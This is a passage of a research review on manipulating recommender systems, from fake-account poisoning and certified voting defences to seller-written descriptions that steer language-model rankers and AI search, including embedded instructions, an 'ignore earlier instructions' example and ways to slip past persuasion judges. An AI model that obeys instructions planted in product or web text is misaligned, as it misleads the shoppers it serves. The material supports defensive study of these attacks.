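Only the VAT study reports an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues adapted the DP attack to the defences on the Gowalla dataset, but do not explain how. Adapting it raised its reach from 2.8 to 3.3 users per 10,000 against VAT, which is within the variation between runs, and from 3.4 to 4.9 against the best competing defence. VAT held up, but DP was already the attack that adversarial training resisted best on this data. The other optimised attack, Rev, reached more than three times as many users against VAT. The researchers say they could not adapt Rev because it depends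 too closely on the recommender's loss function.

VAT changes the loss function, so an attack that depends on the original loss is optimized for the wrong objective. A stronger test would use an adaptive attacker, who could train the substitute recommender with VAT, using some extra computing time, and choose fake profiles that work against it. Until someone runs that test, the figures for Rev mainly show how well VAT works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

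### Promotion with ten accounts

All of these studies give the attacker one fake account for every hundred users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether far fewer would be enough. Their attack first promotes an intermediate product that the intended audience is more likely to accept, and uses the fake accounts to associate the target product with it.

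On a dataset of Amazon book reviews with 21,965 users, ten fake accounts put the target item in the top 20 for 1.14 percent of the intended audience, and five accounts did so for 0.38 percent. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts reached nobody. The percentages would fit 12 and 4 people in a group of 1,050. These numbers are small, but ten accounts reaching 12 people is far more per account than 300 accounts reaching 44.

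These figures are for an audience of users with similar tastes. With a randomly chosen third of all users as the audience, the shares fell to 0.40 percent for ten accounts and 0.01 percent for five. On the MovieLens film data, the effect of a single fake account is hard to distinguish from chance. The account raised the target's hit ratio from 5.82 to 6.20 percent on one recommender, but the ratio without any attack was 5.36 percent in another run. The attackers had part of the same site's data to train their substitute model, and the experiments did not include the checks that real platforms make when people open accounts.

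Finding so few fake accounts is difficult. Mao and colleagues tested an established detector, which had an AUROC of at most 0.22 because it usually ranked fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and get at least 0.78, but would have no reason to do so before seeing the attack. A simple check for unusual pairs of items had an AUROC of 0.72. When only 30 percent of the fake accounts contained such a pair, the check's AUROC fell to 0.61, but the attack's reach also fell by almost half.

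Even a much better detector, one that caught all ten fake accounts and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the genuine ones, would flag about 230 accounts, and about 220 of them would belong to real people. Such errors do less harm if the system reduces an account's weight, as LoRec does, than if it deletes the account.

Mao and colleagues name APR as a possible countermeasure but leave testing robust training to future work. The table of ten fake accounts gives a reason to expect limited protection, because even a few accounts can move an obscure item a long way. Neither the PamaCF study nor the VAT study included an attack that works through an intermediate product, so their results don't show whether robust training would protect against one.

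### Does robustness cost recommenders accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but the PamaCF and VAT studies found that it made recommenders more accurate. The gain depends heavily on the recommender. The table shows the effect of APR when there is no attack. SASRec, in the last row, is a sequential recommender from the LoRec study, and its figures are the percentage of users whose next choice was in the top 10. The other rows give recall for the top 20.

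| Recommender | Data | Without APR (%) | With APR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Gowalla | 11.35 | 13.06 |
| Matrix factorization | Yelp2018 | 3.76 | 4.09 |
| Matrix factorization | MIND | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| LightGCN | Gowalla | 12.54 | 12.71 |
| NeurMF | Gowalla | 9.93 | 10.02 |
| SASRec | MIND | 11.29 | 10.25 |

With adversarial training, matrix factorization performed 15 percent better on Gowalla, two other recommenders performed about 1 percent better on the same data, and SASRec performed 9 percent worse. Some common recommenders therefore lose no performance from adversarial training, but this is not true of recommenders in general.

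The gains probably come from reducing overfitting. The average Gowalla user has visited 34 of about 41,000 places, so a model has little data to learn from and can easily memorise noise. Perturbing the vectors during training makes the noise harder to memorise. Digit classifiers trained on few examples gained accuracy in a similar way.

LoRec kept ε between 0.02 and 0.05 because values above 0.05 tended to make recommendations worse. The other two studies tuned it between 0.1 and 1. If researchers choose the ε that gives good recommendations, they are unlikely to find a large loss of accuracy, but that value may be too small to resist an attack.

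The image and recommender studies also measure different kinds of robustness. The trade-off for images concerns altered inputs, while APR concerns altered vectors, and a model that tolerates small changes to its vectors may still be vulnerable to ten fake accounts. Resisting those accounts would worsen some recommendations, with little effect on average recall. A new product with ten enthusiastic buyers can have the same data as one with ten fake buyers, so a recommender that ignores the second must also ignore the first. This would hurt new and obscure items and the people who would have liked them. None of these studies reports recall separately for such items, so a platform should check it before concluding that its defence does not harm recommendations.

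## Guarantees for models trained on poisoned data

A proof that a model withstands five fake accounts has to cover everything those accounts might contain. Most such proofs rely on voting. The defender trains many models, each on a small part of the data, and has them vote. A planted record can influence only the models trained on it, so a limited number of planted records can change only a limited number of votes. If the winner's lead is too large for those votes to overturn, the planted records cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

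### Splitting the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this idea to classifiers. The defender assigns each training record to one of k partitions, using a fixed formula that depends only on that record, and trains one model on each partition. Adding or deleting a record changes one partition and therefore at most one model's vote.

Suppose 1,000 spam filters, each trained on a separate partition of the data, vote on a message, and 700 vote spam while 300 vote legitimate. A planted record can change at most one filter's vote, which narrows the gap by at most two. After any 199 planted records, the count is at worst 501 to 499, so the message is still classified as spam. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may be assigned to a different partition.

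Even a unanimous vote withstands at most about k/2 changes. More partitions raise this limit but leave each model with less data. The table shows both effects on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Data | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes withstood |
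|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |

A model trained on only twenty images of digits is poor, but the combined vote of 3,000 such models is accurate. On the harder datasets, splitting the data into more partitions weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank. Levine and Feizi got far better results on CIFAR-10 when they assumed that attackers could change only labels. Every model could then learn from all the unlabelled images, and the vote withstood 392 changed labels with 89.0 percent accuracy.

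The k/2 ceiling also limits the share of planted data a vote can withstand. If 10,000 messages are split into partitions of m, the resulting 10,000/m models can withstand at most 5,000/m changes. The SpamBayes attack needed only 1 percent of the training mail, which here is 100 messages. A filter certified against that many changes would need models that each learned from 50 messages or fewer.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this limit applies beyond voting. It conjectures that if accurate predictions need at least m clean records, no method can withstand many more than n/m planted records in a dataset of n records. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

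Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a defender can use a partition certificate without clean data. The counting argument applies to removing messages as well as adding them. If the filters above were trained on mail that already included up to 199 planted messages, removing those messages could not have changed the 700-to-300 verdict.

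### Random samples instead of partitions

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one record can appear in many samples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a guarantee for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. If an attacker alters 100 of 60,000 digit images and each model trains on 100 random ones, about 85 percent of the models see no altered image. In the worst case, the other 15 percent all switch their votes from the winning label to the runner-up, so a label that leads by 31 percentage points still wins.

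With 1,000 models, the vote was correct and certified for 91.1 percent of test images at this budget. Because the defender estimates the lead from a finite number of models, there is a chance of at most 0.1 percent that at least one certificate is wrong. The proof also shows that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

These certificates consider each test input separately, as if the attacker could plant different records for each one, but a real attacker has to use the same set against all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates how many predictions one set can change at once. It also replaces the random samples with a fixed assignment that limits how many models train on each record. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic)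 Finite Aggregation* (2022) likewise reuses each record in a controlled way to strengthen the partition certificate.

### Recommendation lists and PORE

A recommender returns a list of items instead of one label, and attackers poison its data through fake accounts. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends bagging to this case. It samples whole users because a single fake account can rate every item. In MovieLens-100k, which contains about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users, one account could add 1,682 ratings, one for each film. Splitting users into separate partitions would work badly because many recommenders can serve only the users they were trained on, so only one model could vote on each user's recommendations.

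PORE works as follows:

1. Choose s users at random, train a base recommender on their ratings, and repeat this many times.
2. Let each base recommender suggest N′ items to every user in its sample, and none to anyone else.
3. For each user, count how often each item was suggested, and recommend the N items with the highest counts.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit on how often the base recommenders suggest each item the user is known to like, and an upper limit for every other item.
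5. Find the largest r for which at least r of the liked items must stay in the list, whatever e fake accounts do.

This r is the *certified intersection size*. It can differ from user to user, and it falls as e rises.

A small example in the slides by Jia and colleagues has four genuine users, one fake user and samples of two users. The third user is recommended the first film from two clean samples and the second film from the sample shared with the fake user, so the first film wins by two votes to one.

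The proof depends on what an attacker must do to leave fewer than r liked items in a list of ten. At least 11 − r other items have to overtake the liked item that ranks r-th. Jia and colleagues normally set N′ to 1, so a base recommender that trained on a fake account has only one vote to give per user, and the attacker has to divide such votes among all 11 − r rivals. In simplified form, r liked items are safe if the r-th of them has a share of the clean votes above

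(t + b) / (11 − r)

Here t is the ratio of samples with a fake account to clean samples, among samples that include this user, and b is the rivals' combined share of the clean votes.

Suppose a user's three liked films have 20, 12 and 6 percent of the clean votes, and the rivals have 30 percent in total. With one fake account, t is 0.27. The second film needs more than (0.27 + 0.30)/9, or 6.3 percent, and has 12 percent. The third needs more than 7.1 percent but has only 6 percent, so r is 2. With three fake accounts, r drops to 1, and with five it drops to 0.

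The earlier bagging proof treats each rival separately, as if the attacker could give every vote it influences to all of them at once. On MovieLens-10M, the guarantee from that proof fell to zero with a single fake account, while PORE still gave a nonzero guarantee.

### How quickly fake accounts reach the samples

Jia and colleagues used samples of 200 users for MovieLens-100k. If one fake account is added to the 943 genuine users, it appears in 200/944 of the samples, or 21 percent. With five fake accounts, the probability that a sample misses all of them is roughly 0.79⁵, or 30 percent, so the other 70 percent of samples contain at least one.

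The last column of the next table follows from the formula above. The r most popular items cannot all have more than 1/r of the clean votes, so r must be below 11/(1 + t) even in the best case.

| Fake accounts | Samples with at least one | t | Most items any user can have guaranteed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.27 | 8 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.03 | 5 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.26 | 3 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.57 | 1 |
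| 11 | 93% | 12.35 | 0 |

With ten fake accounts, PORE guarantees a user one item only if at least 96 percent of the clean base recommenders agree on it. With eleven, it cannot guarantee any items for any user at these settings.

Smaller samples slow the decline. With 100 users per sample, the ceiling at ten fake accounts rises from one item to three, but the base recommenders learn from fewer people and agree less. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger samples gave stronger guarantees against a few fake accounts but weaker ones against many.

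### Certified precision on MovieLens

Precision is the share of recommended items that are among the user's held-out choices. *Certified precision* is the lowest value it can take under any attack with e fake accounts, and for each user it is at least r/N. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports certified precision for PORE and its own method on MovieLens-100k, with lists of ten films. The table gives averages over users, in percent.

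| Fake accounts | PORE | Lai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Without an attack, each PORE list contains about two films that the user went on to choose. With three fake accounts, the guaranteed average falls to 0.56. With ten, it falls to 0.15, so at most 15 percent of users have even one guaranteed film. Ten accounts is about one for every hundred users, the proportion used in most tests of adversarial training for recommenders.

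These are lower limits, and a real attack may do much less damage. Like the bagging certificates, they assume the worst attack for each user separately. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) obtained much larger guarantees for classifiers of items in a network by assuming that the attacker must use the same set of fake entries against all targets. The same approach might help here, since an attacker who wants to spoil everyone's recommendations has only one set of fake accounts.

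Lai and colleagues improved on PORE by assuming that each fake account rates at most ten films. Their system deletes users at random and also deletes some ratings of those who remain. If it removes 90 percent of users and 80 percent of the remaining ratings, a surviving fake account loses all ten ratings about 11 percent of the time. This raises the chance that a fake account has no influence only from 90 to 91.1 percent, but with ten fake accounts, the share of samples free of their influence rises from 35 to 39 percent. The assumption is optimistic, because the average MovieLens-100k user has rated 106 films. A fake account with 30 ratings would look ordinary and fall outside the guarantee.

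PORE loses little ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues compared single recommenders with their PORE versions, using somewhat larger samples. On MovieLens-100k, precision rose slightly for both algorithms they tried. On MovieLens-1M, it fell from 27.0 to 26.3 percent for one and rose from 32.4 to 36.3 percent for the other.

### Promotion of a chosen item

PORE guarantees that some good recommendations survive, but someone promoting a product needs only one place in the list. At the settings above, a single fake account leaves at least two of the ten places without a guarantee. This matters because, as *Spattack* (2025) notes, promotion is usually more harmful in practice than general damage. PORE does not limit how many genuine users can see a promoted item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

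Their theorem seems to allow a simple version of that limit. It holds for any set of items, so an operator could choose every item except the suspected target and check whether all ten of a user's recommendations must come from that set. If they must, the target cannot appear among them. If each base recommender suggests ten items instead of one, the target is excluded when the tenth item's share of the user's clean samples exceeds the target's share by more than t. With samples of 200, this is possible for one fake account, or for two if the base recommenders agree strongly, but never for three, because t then exceeds 1. Jia and colleagues did not test this use of the theorem, and the operator would have to repeat the check for every item that somebody might promote.

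For language models, Ghitu and Wicker have built a certificate against one bad outcome. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 50 votes for the leader, 30 for the runner-up and 5 for a harmful word. The ordinary certificate covers nine changes to the training data, since ten could bring the runner-up level with the leader. The harmful word needs 24 changes to win, because it has to overtake both other words. Ghitu and Wicker used this method to certify the actions of AI agents when an attacker can modify up to 0.5 percent of the training data. A recommender would probably gain less from it, because a promoted product only has to reach the top ten.

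*Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) certifies a limit on the extra exposure a chosen new item can gain when its seller changes how it is presented, for example its cover or title. It does not cover fake accounts. In its main test, no item gained more than 12 points of exposure, and the certified limit was above the measured gain in every case.

### Larger sites and data that is already poisoned

The main PORE experiments used 100,000 base recommenders for a site with 943 users. Far fewer would still make good recommendations, but the estimates of the vote shares would be looser and the certificates weaker. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 base recommenders, on 5,000 users each, because each one took longer to train.

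The number of base recommenders needed rises steeply with the number of users. In the attack by Mao and colleagues, ten fake accounts were about 0.05 percent of the user base. On a site with a million users, the same share is 500 accounts, which may still be cheap to create. To keep half of the samples free of fake accounts, each sample could contain at most about 1,400 users, so each user would be in only 0.14 percent of the samples. Giving that user as many votes as a MovieLens-100k user gets would take about 15 million base recommenders.

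Calculating a PORE certificate also requires ratings that contain no fake accounts. Researchers can treat MovieLens as clean, but the operator of an open site can't be sure that attackers haven't already planted data. As with partitions, it should be possible to reverse the argument and use poisoned votes to work out what the system would have recommended with clean data. Jia and colleagues do not do this, and their published figures all start from data assumed to be clean.

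Other research could strengthen these guarantees. PORE makes no assumptions about how its base recommenders learn, so it has to allow for a single fake account completely changing the output of any recommender trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the individual models to measure their actual worst case, but only for changed labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process itself and could be combined with voting. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) limits the damage each fake identity can do, but the damage adds up if fake identities are easy to create. None of these methods yet gives a large open site a useful limit on how many people an attacker can reach with a chosen product by using fake accounts.

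## Recommenders that read text written by sellers

Recommenders that learn from ratings and clicks can be manipulated with fake accounts. Some newer recommenders instead use a language model to read product descriptions and rank the products. Sellers write those descriptions, so they can try to change the ranking through a form of evasion, editing their text without opening any accounts or planting any training data.

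### How a language model ranks products

In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to rank with a language model. A pointwise ranker scores each product separately. A pairwise ranker compares two products at a time and builds an order from the results. A listwise ranker receives the shopper's request and all the product descriptions in one prompt, and writes out the full ranking. Most of the attacks below target listwise rankers.

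In a listwise prompt, the platform's instructions, the shopper's request and the sellers' descriptions form one continuous text. The model should use a description only as information about a product, but the format does not guarantee this, so an argument or a command in a description can also affect the ranking.

The order of the products in the prompt also affects their ranking. In a test on film recommendations, *Ranked by Position* (2026) found that moving a film to a favourable position in the prompt raised it by 1.86 ranks on average, while a simple edit to its text raised it by 0.33. Testers who don't shuffle the products can therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of the text.

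*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical AI search engine, which retrieves candidate pages, selects a few with a smaller ranking model, and has a language model write an answer that cites them. A page that isn't selected has almost no chance of being seen. This has created a business called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which edits content so that AI systems show it more prominently.

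### Where improvement becomes manipulation

Sellers can change a description in four main ways:

- Honest improvement adds true and useful facts, such as which car models a hose fits.
- Persuasive rewriting argues for the product, for example with expert quotations, customer stories or criticism of rivals. The claims may be true or invented.
- Optimised strings are sequences of words that a computer search has selected because they raise the product's rank. They are often garbled.
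- Embedded instructions address the language model directly and tell it what to recommend.

Optimised strings and embedded instructions are plainly attempts to manipulate the model, since they tell a shopper nothing. Researchers disagree about whether persuasive rewriting is also manipulation. The two main studies of these attacks both test rewrites that add quotations, citations or statistics, or that make the text sound more authoritative. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies all four as "white-hat", meaning legitimate optimisation, but *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as manipulation that a defence should catch, because the language model doing the rewriting can invent the quotations and figures.

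Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent, which makes them hard to tell apart by reading. A company that measured its kettle's boiling time and one that made up the figure could write the same sentence. A platform would need outside evidence, such as a test report, to distinguish them.

### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 ways of raising a product's rank, which earlier researchers had tested with different data, prompts and models. They used 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and made every item the target once, for 729 targets in total. Each method could change only the target's own description. To cancel out the effect of position, they ranked each list in ten random orders and took the target's median rank. They measured

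gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

so moving from seventh to fourth in a list of ten is a gain of 3/9, or 0.33.

Three of the methods have access to the ranking model's weights and use gradients to build optimised strings. TAP, a search method without this access, prompts a language model for additions to the description, submits them to the ranker, and develops those that rank best. Zero-Shot prompts once for a persuasive addition and uses no feedback. The other ten methods rewrite the whole description in a fixed style without using the ranker.

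The table shows average gains for eight methods on the four language models used as rankers. Methods that needed a ranker to develop their texts used Llama 3.1, and the researchers tested the same texts on the other three models.

| Method | Type | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | optimised string | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| StealthRank | optimised string | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
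| Zero-Shot | one persuasive addition | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Authoritative | rewrite | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Statistics | rewrite | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Quotes | rewrite | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
| Content Improvement | rewrite, all styles combined | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| TAP | search with feedback | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |

The methods with the most access did worst. The third optimised-string method, STS, worked on only 30 targets and gained 0.013. On Llama, TAP gained 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24 percent of targets to first place. Its lead over Content Improvement is uncertain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the two methods performed about equally.

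This result depends on what each attacker knew. The gradient methods had access to the model's weights but not the platform's ranking prompt, so they optimised their strings for a different prompt. TAP tested its texts on the deployed system and could see which ones worked. A gradient attack optimised for the real prompt might do much better, but Nimase and colleagues did not test one. Keeping the model's weights secret therefore gives a platform little protection if sellers can try different descriptions and see how they rank.

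All four rankers date from 2024, and the gains differed a lot between them. The results are better evidence of which methods work than of how far a seller could rise in a current system's rankings.

### How the test script changes the result

RAF, the method of Xing and colleagues, looked much stronger in their own tests, which used Llama 3.1 and product lists from the STSData collection. The average product would rank 5.5 out of ten without an attack, and RAF brought this to between 3.3 and 4.4, depending on the type of product. The gain averaged about 0.20 over the three types, whereas no method in GEO-Bench gained more than 0.07 on STSData.

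Nimase and colleagues measured the effect of the test conditions by scoring texts produced by StealthRank's published software twice on the same model, first with StealthRank's script and then with their own.

| Data | Gain, StealthRank's script | Gain, GEO-Bench's script | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
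| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average of the five | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The attack texts were identical, but the average gain fell to a fifth. StealthRank's script formatted the prompt for an older version of Llama, listed the products differently and worded the request differently. It also didn't take the median over ten random orders, as GEO-Bench does. The researchers did not test these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most. One of them, Xiyang Hu, helped develop RAF and StealthRank, so they probably didn't set out to make those methods look weak.

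### What filters leave behind

A platform could restore the original text of any description that looks manipulated. Nimase and colleagues tried this with two filters. The first flags descriptions that contain any of 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The second is a judge, a language model that estimates how likely a description is to contain content meant to influence a ranking system. The word filter flagged 6 percent of the original descriptions, and they set the judge's threshold to match that rate. Using both filters raised this false positive rate to 10 percent.

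The next table shows the average gain on Llama before and after filtering. The average after filtering counts every flagged edit as a gain of zero. "TAP, Qwen" uses a different language model to write the additions.

| Method | Edits the judge flags (%) | Gain before filtering | Left after judge | Left after keyword filter | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 76 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
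| Statistics | 74 | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| TAP, Llama | 60 | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen | 22 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 31 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| LLM Guidance | 18 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Authoritative | 10 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The judge removed all of the gain from optimised strings but missed many persuasive texts. It flagged 31 percent of Content Improvement edits, but most of those had not promoted their product, so the gain fell only to 0.108, rather than to the 0.086 expected if the flagged edits had been typical. The keyword filter did much better than the judge against Content Improvement but much worse against Statistics. Filters that flag unpredictable text also catch optimised strings, but they would pass the rewrites and TAP's additions, which made descriptions more predictable than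 the originals.

Thresholds did not carry over well between catalogues. A judge threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest descriptions in four of the catalogues flagged 43 percent of those in STSData.

None of the attackers took the judge into account. Even so, changing the model that wrote TAP's additions cut the share that the judge flagged from 60 to 22 percent and barely changed the gain before filtering. An adaptive attacker, who could search for text that both raises an item's rank and passes the judge, would probably do better still.

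### SCI-Defense and the signs of persuasion

Yu and colleagues built their defence, SCI-Defense, around a more specific question. Their judge gives each listing a score from 0 to 1 for each of five persuasive devices:

- appeals to authority, such as stacked certifications and expert endorsements
- social proof, such as inflated numbers of satisfied customers
- scarcity and urgency
- comparisons that disparage rivals
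- a story or chain of reasoning that leads the reader to choose the product

The judge doesn't assess whether claims are true. The total score S is the larger of two numbers, a weighted average of the five scores and

0.5 + 0.6·(m − 0.65)

where m is the highest of the five. The second number counts only if m is at least 0.65, and the system flags a listing if S reaches 0.55. The judge usually scores in steps of 0.1. A listing with one device at 0.8 gets 0.59 and is flagged, while a listing with one device at 0.7 and nothing else gets 0.53 and passes. So does a listing that scores 0.5 on all five. Two smaller filters look for unnatural text and inflated relevance. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

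The main test used an existing attack called CORE, which adds either a chain of reasoning or a set of customer reviews to a listing and revises it until the product ranks first or five rounds have passed. Of 1,152 attacked items, 57 percent reached the top three, compared with 17 percent without an attack. SCI-Defense detected 89.6 percent of the reasoning attacks and 96.2 percent of the review attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.2 percent. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three.

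SCI-Defense caught 97.5 percent of reasoning attacks and 100 percent of review attacks on Amazon listings, but only 50.0 percent of reasoning attacks and 77.1 percent of review attacks on web passages. The judge gave lower scores to arguments for informational pages because they sound less like sales pitches. The web test had only 96 queries, and only 30 of its attacks moved a page into the top three.

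Platforms could also paraphrase every description before ranking, or cut each one to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared these options on 120 Amazon queries with 105 successful attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings altered or demoted | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 98 of 105 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Cutting to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 100% | 4.5% |
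| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

SCI-Defense did the least harm to honest sellers. But even a false positive rate of 1.2 percent would wrongly flag 12,000 listings in a catalogue of a million honest ones. If errors were independent, about one in nine searches with ten honest candidates would include a wrongly demoted item.

The advantage also disappeared for subtler rewrites. Of 51 successful rewrites that added things like quotations, statistics or a more confident tone, paraphrasing blocked 35 and SCI-Defense blocked 10. SCI-Defense caught 70 percent of all rewrites with invented quotations but under 3 percent of those with added statistics or a more authoritative tone. It flagged less than 1 percent of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, although these texts improved the product's rank in 17.5 percent of cases.

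### Attackers who know the judge

Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the defence, so the figures of 89.6 and 96.2 percent apply to an oblivious attacker. Results against an adaptive attacker can differ greatly, as they did for PAD-SMA, the Android malware detector.

Two of their tests address this in part. A simple length check had spotted CORE's texts almost as well as SCI-Defense did, so the first test shortened them to the length of honest descriptions. The shortened texts got past the length check, but only 17.5 to 19 percent of the items reached the top three, compared with 51 percent for the full texts. SCI-Defense reduced this only to between 15 and 19 percent, because the texts that succeeded were too mild to reach its threshold. In the second test, the texts blended several kinds of persuasion so gently that none stood out. SCI-Defense caught 26 percent of these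 texts but stopped none of the six that succeeded.

Neither test had an attacker search for texts that keep the judge's scores low, and the researchers leave a full adaptive evaluation to future work. Such a search would probably find texts that use several devices in moderation, since under the formula these stay below the threshold. Nobody has measured how much promotion an attacker would have to give up to evade the defence. The shortened texts suggest that it could be a lot, which would make the defence useful even if attackers can evade it.

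Another reason for caution is that one model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and it may easily recognise its own style of argument. When a larger model from the same family judged the texts, the results were similar. The attacked item was also always last in a fixed order, so the test did not separate the effect of position from the effect of the text. TopCited.ai, which one of the researchers lists as an affiliation, already uses SCI-Defense.

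Li and colleagues designed GEO Defender to avoid relying on a list of persuasive devices. It trains the model that selects pages for an AI search engine on pairs of original and rewritten pages, so that the model learns to prefer the original. A second stage gives the language model written advice about which sources to trust. Averaged over seven attacks and five language models, the attack success rate fell from 50.32 to 6.20 percent, while the system kept 94.12 percent of its use of honest sources. But the training treats every rewritten page as an attack, so if a small business pays for an honest rewrite of a poorly written page, the system might rank the better version lower.

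### GuardAgent and manipulated titles

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) addresses smaller edits, mostly to product titles and business names. Its detector starts with a short list of rules for spotting manipulation. In training, it must pick the manipulated text from pairs in which the other text is honest. After every three mistakes, a language model compares the texts in the misjudged pairs and revises the rules. To judge a new title, the detector uses the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples.

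The test attacks introduced typos or stray punctuation, replaced words with synonyms, added positive words or rewrote the whole title. The researchers used only edits that had successfully promoted an item.

| Detector | Amazon: caught (%) | Amazon: false positives (%) | Yelp: caught (%) | Yelp: false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no rules | 32 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Language model, starting rules | 75 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
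| GuardAgent | 88 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Predictability of the text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learning from mistakes clearly helped the detector. It was worst at catching synonyms, particularly on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an odd word is not suspicious. Half of the test texts were manipulated, far more than a real shop would expect. If one title in a hundred were manipulated, the detector would correctly flag 88 of 10,000 Amazon titles and wrongly flag about 297.

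Yang and colleagues call the detector adaptive because it learns, but none of the attacks in their test was designed to evade it. It caught every example of one attack that was missing from its training, but the published example of that attack contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore earlier instructions, so most detectors that look for manipulation should flag it. The detector also needs labels showing which text in each pair was manipulated, and a platform often won't have them.

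### Changing one web page among many

An assistant that searches the web reads many pages before it recommends a hotel or restaurant, and a business may control only one of them. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested whether editing one page is enough to make an assistant rank a chosen business first. They used two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and four requests for travel recommendations, such as the top five restaurants in a large city. For each request and model, they saved the pages from a real search. An attacking model then edited the saved copy of one page, and the tested model received the same pages in the same order. The attacking model was given the result and could revise its edits up to 20 times.

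The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Without edits, it never came first in 160 attempts. Only 12 trials succeeded on the first attempt, so most successes took more than one. When the researchers reused the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first in 80.5 percent of them (93.6 percent for Haiku and 58.3 percent for Sonnet).

When the attacker added visible text that presented a ranking or an evaluation as fact, the business reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 when the visible text told the model what to recommend. Sonnet sometimes identified the latter as embedded instructions and named the page they came from. A defence that detects only instructions would therefore miss the more effective attack.

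The 124 trials are not independent, because they come from only eight combinations of request and model. The attacker could also make false claims, so the results do not show what an honest business could achieve. Caville and colleagues did not edit any live pages. In a real search, the edited page would also have to be found and selected, and the other pages could change from day to day.

### Companies that steer AI recommendations

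Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* reports that growing numbers of small and medium-sized companies spend heavily to get favourable mentions from chatbots. Evan Bailyn, who runs an optimisation firm, said that on average AI systems now supply 44 percent of the visitors referred to his clients' websites. His clients pay for optimisation, so they are not typical. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes steps to detect low-credibility sources, and Google said that its AI search features rely on ranking systems it has long defended against manipulation.

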